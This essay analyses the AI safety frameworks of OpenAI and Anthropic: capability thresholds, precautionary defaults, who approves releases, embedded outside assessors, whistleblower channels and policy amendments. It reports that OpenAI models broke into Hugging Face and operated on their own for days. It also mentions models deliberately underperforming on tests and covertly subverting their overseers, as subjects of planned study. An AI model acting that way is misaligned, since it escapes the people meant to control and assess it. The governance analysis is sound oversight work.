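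OpenAI's rule for internal use has already caused a dispute about its wording. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with a High level of cyber ability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections against a model that causes harm on its own initiative. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model at that level, and safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to put the safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are required only when the cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods (Fortune, 2026). It said the model had not demonstrated this autonomy.

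The framework's text partly supports both readings. OpenAI's phrase appears in the main table's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition, which supports the critics. In a separate table, however, OpenAI names a report on misalignment safeguards as its potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High abilities, which supports the company's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also qualifies the requirement with "probably".

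OpenAI's reading makes the trigger weak, even if the company is right about the wording. It classes long-range autonomy as a Research Category because it does not yet fully understand how that ability leads to harm. On this reading, it would owe the safeguards only after it detected an ability it was still learning to assess. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reportedly operated independently for days. Fortune wrote that this would seem to meet the condition.

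Incidents can also trigger a review. OpenAI's framework requires it to re-examine its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. A company can't choose when an incident happens, so it has less room to put off the review. But the review comes after the harm, and the company must first learn of the incident. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI established that its own models were responsible.

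The break-in also led OpenAI to move some of its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that regulators expect in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

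### High and Critical capability

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It has Critical capability if it opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

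In biology, for example, a model counts as High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without a human.

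In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. To reach Critical, it must find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement use its own research in 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months.

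At the High level, OpenAI may keep developing the model but needs stronger security around it. In biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to outsiders. In self-improvement, High capability requires only the security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because even an unreleased model could be stolen or escape its restrictions.

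When OpenAI published the framework, it had not decided what safeguards the Critical thresholds would require. For every Critical threshold, it promised instead to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This looks like the firmest default in the document, although taken literally it lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the specification, which is easier than making the safeguards work. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI could not comply in good faith with a specification alone.

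OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still working on the update in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post published on 1 September, both classes Astra as Critical and sets out the required safeguards. OpenAI was therefore settling the hardest part of its standard under the commercial pressure of already having a model to apply it to.

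OpenAI changed its rule for the lower threshold, High, in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported, but the new version of its framework allowed the release of High models with safeguards. Whether this lowered the standard depends on which safeguards OpenAI accepts as good enough, because the framework now assesses capability separately from risk. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, then assesses whether safeguards make the deployment safe. A High model with excellent safeguards might therefore pose less risk than a weaker model with poor ones.

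### What the review has to find

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company could keep a model under its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that the model was "sufficiently below" the capability thresholds, meaning the model was unlikely to reach them without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. Anthropic had to argue that the model was safe, and failing to find danger was not enough.

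Anthropic had dropped its list of prescribed tests in October 2024 in favour of this approach. Fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. For automated AI research, however, Anthropic kept a simpler checkpoint. If a model could not independently do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic could rule out the more advanced abilities. An outsider with access to the model could run a similar test.

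If a model was too capable for ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to find that stronger ones were robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse and that the model's weights were "highly protected" against theft by anyone other than a state. Anthropic gave no failure rate for either requirement, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a given defence passed.

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a Safeguards Report, the company identifies each way the harm could occur and matches it to particular safeguards. It also gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, notes any limitations in that evidence, and assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI might argue, for instance, that jailbreaks fail, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers have access.

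For each deployment, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what level it must reach. These levels can be numerical, but OpenAI treats the examples in its framework as illustrations. No single number combines the results, and OpenAI describes the final question as whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other developers' models already create. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

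In version 3.4, Anthropic presents its ideal standard as recommendations for the whole industry. It says a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, using its models or stealing the weights will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for simpler biological and chemical weapons, but does not guarantee it. It had found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It also concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like.

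For its own decisions, Anthropic explains in a Risk Report whether it believes that the benefits justify the risks. In the invented example, reviewers who agree on the 3% figure could still reach different decisions if they apply different standards. The model fails any review with an absolute limit of 1%. It might pass a review of added risk if a rival has already released something equally dangerous, because it would then add little. It could also pass a review that weighs benefits against risks, if the company thought the benefits large enough.

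Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Outsiders can then see how much risk the company is accepting. They can also check whether its argument is coherent and whether it has kept to the safeguards it described. In version 3.4, it promises to disclose every redaction in the public report and to try to give a brief reason for each.

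For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead, subject to redactions. But outsiders can seldom repeat the most important measurements, because these depend on a version of the model that refuses hardly any requests, which OpenAI has good reason not to hand out. Readers therefore have to take much of the evidence on trust, though they can still judge the argument OpenAI builds on it.

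### When the tests do not settle the matter

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework said that if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company would then apply stronger safeguards and check whether the model needed even stronger ones. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 under this rule.

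Suppose a company tests ten models for such abilities. The tests rule them out in five models, find them in one and are inconclusive for four. Under the precautionary default, the company must apply the stronger safeguards to the model with the abilities and the four in doubt. If it has promised only to consider stronger safeguards in cases of doubt, it must apply them to one model and can decide about the other four as it likes.

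A precautionary default also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since only good evidence can exempt a model from the extra restrictions. A duty to consider doesn't, because vague results don't lead to extra restrictions. Breaches of a precautionary rule are also easier to detect. If a company admits that its tests were inconclusive and then releases the model with ordinary safeguards, anyone can see that it has broken the rule. To show that it failed to consider something, a critic would need to know what the company discussed in private.

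Version 2.2 still had gaps. If Anthropic could not put the stronger safeguards in place immediately, it only had to "act promptly" to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. For cyberattacks, it had set no threshold and could run its tests before or after deployment.

Version 3.4 has no general rule that a model must be treated as dangerous when its safety is in doubt. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, a line absent from the February version. This is a weak duty because it only requires Anthropic to consider a pause, though an employee who thinks one is needed can cite it. A missing Risk Report would break the publication schedule, but no clause requires Anthropic to withdraw a model because the report is late.

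Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model past the threshold for automated research, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments.

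Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic says it will often lack. Without that evidence, the promise to delay may not apply, in which case the company has to use its best judgement. Under version 2.2, by contrast, missing evidence about Anthropic's own model led to tighter safeguards.

OpenAI treats doubt about safeguards more strictly than doubt about capability. Once it has classified a model as High capability, it cannot deploy the model until the Safety Advisory Group is confident enough in the safeguards to recommend deployment and the company's leaders approve. If the group is unsure about the safeguards, it can ask for more evidence, and OpenAI cannot deploy the model in the meantime. But if the group is unsure whether the model is High, it may order further research or use its judgement. The framework has no general rule that an unresolved case counts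 as High.

Several provisions of OpenAI's framework lean towards caution. OpenAI treats any single set of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model can deliberately underperform in tests, the company will adopt a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. It will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. At the Critical level, the extra protections apply even to models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. This comes close to a precautionary rule, since a forecast can be wrong, but OpenAI makes the forecast and could decline to make one. The framework attaches no fixed consequence to "cannot rule out", the phrase OpenAI used about Astra.

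| Framework | Trigger | Standard | Default in cases of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Model "sufficiently below" the thresholds, or stronger safeguards in place | Treat the model as past the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model; a finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | A published explanation of whether benefits justify risks | No fixed result; the company "would strongly consider" a pause |
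| OpenAI, High | Planned deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before deployment | Doubt about safeguards delays deployment; doubt about capability goes to the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model has reached Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | The same standard, during development as well | Halt until OpenAI specifies suitable safeguards |
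| OpenAI, stage reviews of November 2026 | Move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release | Combined protections sufficient for the model's abilities and access | Model stays at its present stage |

A precautionary default can become very burdensome, which is a serious objection to combining it with safeguards that nobody can yet build. Anthropic's biology tests are now so inconclusive that, under such a default, the company might have had to treat every new model as past thresholds whose security requirements it could not meet alone.

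It is much weaker when the default only keeps a model where it is. Under OpenAI's stage reviews, a doubtful model stays in its sealed research environment, where researchers can keep studying it while staff gather more evidence. This might cost the company weeks or months of sales. A developer could accept that cost in advance, provided it also stated what evidence would allow the model to leave that environment.

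## Who makes the later decision, and who can overrule it?

The effectiveness of holding back a model that may be unsafe depends on who can approve its release and whether anyone else can block it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both involve many people in release decisions, but most of them cannot stop a release. The decision-maker may reject an adviser's opinion. If the company needs a body's consent, it has to wait until that body agrees. If a body has a veto, the release goes ahead unless that body objects. Bodies with only after-the-fact oversight learn of a decision once it is made, and can then ask questions or press for a change.

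Suppose a board committee receives a long assessment on Friday and has not finished reading it by Monday, when the company plans to release the model. The release waits if the company needs the committee's consent, but goes ahead if the committee has only a veto and has not used it.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

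In February, Anthropic gave the job of criticising the draft to "separate internal reviewers". The current text requires only that the company seek comprehensive feedback, so the critics no longer have to be separate from the authors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of possible breaches and interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. The report needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive, so the officer can probably block it. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy has no procedure for when the two disagree. A chief executive determined to go ahead could presumably replace the officer with someone willing to approve the report, though colleagues would notice.

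After approving the report, the two send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to elect a growing share of its directors. Under the policy, then, both bodies ordinarily oversee these decisions only after they are made.

The board could still use its general power to dismiss the chief executive. One reader, commenting on the 2023 LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argued that the board could lawfully do this even at great cost to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, so the board would only have to show that it had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. The same reader doubted that the Trust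 would be a meaningful check in practice. Dismissal is also too drastic a remedy for most disagreements about a single model.

When Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, either the board or the Trust can block the Risk Report by withholding consent. Williams and Freund describe this as extra oversight for special cases, but such cases may become more common. As models improve and absolute risk becomes harder to rule out, a company that wants to keep going will probably rely more on comparisons with its rivals.

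However, approval is needed only if someone decides that the comparison plays "a major role", and the officer who interprets the policy is also one of the two people whose decision would then need approval. The board and the Trust also approve the report, not each release, so they may be voting on a model that customers have had for months. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it explains in the next one how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

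### The Trust and the outside reviewers

The Trust gained some influence over evidence in April 2026, when Anthropic authorised it in version 3.2 to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must carry out any review the Trust requests, although the result may stay private. It also promised to brief the Trust regularly. Under the February version, the Trust had no stated right to request a review, and Anthropic only had to consult it about reviewers.

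The Trust cannot use any of these powers to stop a release directly. They matter more when Anthropic also needs the Trust's consent, because the trustees could request a review and refuse to vote until they had read it. The trustees would have to insist on this delay, because outside reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

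Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company. A close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic also disqualifies an individual. Reviewers should have a reputation to protect, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

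The reviewers see a report with almost nothing removed, apart from material that Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. They then comment publicly on its reasoning, any conclusions they reject and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Their public review is advisory, so the company can still go ahead if it is hostile.

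### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. After staff write their reports on a model, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections the model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can "approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The advisory group can therefore slow a release but has no final power to forbid one.

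OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had consolidated all safety governance under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Short terms also give a chair less time to build the standing needed to resist a chief executive.

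The board committee has more formal power. In September 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI was turning the committee into an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. This authority is a veto, since a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so it is somewhat separate from the people who sell the models. It still depends on those people to tell it about problems early enough for it to act.

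The decision path is less certain under the stage reviews of November 2026. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, but did not identify who makes them. As written, a team could approve a move without consulting the group and still follow the process in the post. The wording may reflect the number of models involved, since a senior committee cannot study every routine step, but a rule for that purpose would state which models must go to the group. The framework's requirements still apply to the releases and internal uses it covers.

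### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All three keep the later decision inside the company. Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind sent the plan for a model that had reached an alert threshold to internal councils for approval. Meta's framework of the same month let a leadership team approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates.

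The plan needs the consent of Google DeepMind's councils, which gives them more power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the councils' members work for Google, so their independence depends on how the company treats employees who refuse consent.

| Body | Part in the decision | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Decision |
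| Anthropic's board | Receives the decision; must approve reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | After-the-fact oversight, with consent in those cases |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, and can order outside reviews and approve reviewers | After-the-fact oversight, with consent in those cases |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Comment on the report | Advice, usually public |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Advice |
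| OpenAI's leaders | Approve or reject the recommendation | Decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Oversees decisions and can delay launches | Oversight, with a veto |

### Whether the decision-maker also answers for revenue

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people responsible for the company's commercial success make the final decision. A chief executive who delays a model has to explain the lost sales to investors, and both companies have needed to impress investors in 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the advisory group are more involved in safety work, but they are employees or leaders of the company that wants to release the model. The trustees and the foundation's committee, who are less involved in sales, usually join the process late.

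There is a reasonable case for letting the chief executive decide. A chief executive knows what a delay would cost the company, can order staff to fix the problem and is easy to blame afterwards. Someone who loses nothing from a delay might block too many releases.

A company can let its chief executive decide most releases and still require a more independent body to consent to the most dangerous ones. Williams and Freund, for example, suggest requiring board approval above a certain level of capability. This requirement would depend on the model itself, which is easier to identify than the point at which an argument about rivals becomes important.

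### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first round. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the scheme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September.

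Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They can also talk to some of the researchers. thezvi collects the terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would reveal it | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and may withhold some information |
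| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests missed | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

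Apollo Research has negotiated the most detailed publication rights. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They plan to publish two reports. The first will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their overseers. The second will examine whether models attempt this in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

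Apollo's assessors can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are very useful because they let readers distinguish an investigation that found nothing from one that was unable to check, though readers still can't see what OpenAI withheld.

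Goodfire's role is the least like an independent review. Goodfire will publish some lessons, but it is mainly helping OpenAI debug its models, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

No assessor has an announced power to delay a release. Assessors can examine, test and report, and OpenAI's leaders can act on their findings or proceed despite them. A worrying result might persuade the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee to delay a release. The terms also don't require OpenAI to wait for an assessment to finish before releasing a model. If Apollo started when OpenAI made its announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could release several models before then.

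Transluce may eventually come closest to the release decision. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the first assessment as a review of the scope and quality of the company's tests, which provide evidence for release decisions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect those decisions.

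### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics complained almost at once that Altman had promised more than this. In October METR had said that an outside evaluator would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The November terms fall well short of that. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an investigator might learn what staff worry about among themselves.

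Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves the members of the assessing teams and chooses which staff they meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These reasons are often legitimate, since an outsider with a copy of everything would attract thieves. But OpenAI decides whether they apply, so it keeps much of the control that an independent assessment should remove.

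OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

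Both sides may be right about the facts, since the access is deep in a few places but is not what an employee has. thezvi welcomes the assessments and praises the choice of assessors, but points out that none of the four will do what he considers an evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission is serious for deferred decisions because an assessor could discover a dangerous tendency in a model without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed it.

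Outside assessors need enough time as well as access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI on site. They had two days at first, and six in total after further invitations. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even with complete access, an assessor would miss a great deal in six days, so the four months that Apollo has secured may be as valuable as any additional access.

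### OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's leaders and board committee depend on the staff who measure models' dangerous abilities. In August 2026, people disputed whether the company still had a team for this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. The company reportedly called the change streamlining before its stock market listing.

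An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view of the dangers. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one, and that the advisory group is supposed to bring the evidence together anyway. OpenAI had also told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work, so the division was not entirely new. Still, the break-in made July an awkward time to divide the work further.

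Who the safety team reports to may matter more than what the team is called. Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety in July, when Johannes Heidecke left, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. OpenAI also placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. They may well catch problems sooner, but Glaese, who supervises the people measuring a model's dangers, is now also responsible for research, and a bad finding could delay her own department's work.

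### How staff can report a breach

Employees often learn that a review has gone wrong before any board member does. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

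Anthropic promises to investigate reports of breaches promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

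Staff need to know what happened before they can report it. Until July, Anthropic had promised the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now shares the complete report with at least 200 employees and gives everyone with regular clearance a minimally redacted version, because some of the information was too sensitive to spread through a growing company. Two hundred readers are still enough to make a misleading report risky for the people who approve it.

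These channels suit clear breaches of procedure. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. An employee could have reported either. But the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the decision to approve a model. If they read an alarming Risk Report and approve the model because they decide that the benefits justify the risk, an employee who thinks this reckless has no breach to report. The annual outside review of compliance has the same limit, since it does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound.

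### The dismissed researchers' letter

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. On 8 October they published a letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they had addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. These bodies are supposed to question OpenAI's leaders.

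The fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that their dismissals, and the way the company had announced them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors and preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning. They said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their contacts with outsiders, and denied being the source of a press leak.

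Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking the company's intellectual property.

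OpenAI gives a different account. On 1 October it told AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports. Its research leaders replied to the letter the day after it was published, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said the company was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI announced the four agreements five weeks later, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to abandon the scheme did not come true.

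OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its accusation, and the researchers can't prove what its managers were thinking. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. The alleged misconduct concerned contact with an outside evaluator, which also matters because employees elsewhere in the company could not easily tell which conversations had crossed the line.

All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after a public promise. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The October dismissals give employees good reason to keep quiet, whichever account of them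 is true.

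## Can a developer change the commitment before the review takes place?

Anthropic and OpenAI can both change their safety policies through their ordinary internal procedures. Anthropic has made several changes shortly before a promise was due, and OpenAI began to rewrite its framework when one of its models was close to the highest threshold. Employees and outside assessors can only report a breach of the policy in force at the time, so they may have nothing to report if the company has already changed it.

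### Who can amend the policy, and with how much notice

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give anyone advance notice, so it could publish a weaker rule and release a model under it on the same day.

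Changing the policy takes more agreement than most decisions made under it, because the chief executive and the officer can approve most Risk Reports by themselves. Anthropic needs the Trust's consent for a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals, but the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy. The board could therefore remove the Trust's right of consent even if the Trust objected. Outsiders would notice the change, and the trustees elect some of the directors, so the trustees would have ways to resist. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

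The amendment clause requires Anthropic to record what changed but not to explain why. Anthropic usually gives reasons anyway, and it publishes marked-up comparisons of several versions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. These practices make a secret change unlikely, though a reader who relies on summaries can still miss something. For example, Anthropic's website announcement of version 3.1 described two clarifications and some small style edits, but the changelog lists a third point, about how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports.

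OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can approve or reject it, as they can the group's recommendations about models. Some newer laws require developers to publish and justify changes to the frameworks they keep under those laws, but leave the drafting to the developers.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

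Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a duty to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | An argument for the model's safety replaces fixed tests; safeguards described by their results |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next safety level in advance |
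| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause pledge dropped; Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated openly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised; new wording on when a single model needs its own analysis |
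| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again; complete Risk Reports go to fewer staff |

Anthropic's promise to pause went through three forms. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original, which said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not comply with its safety procedures in time. Those procedures were fairly specific, so a pause depended on whether Anthropic had taken particular steps.

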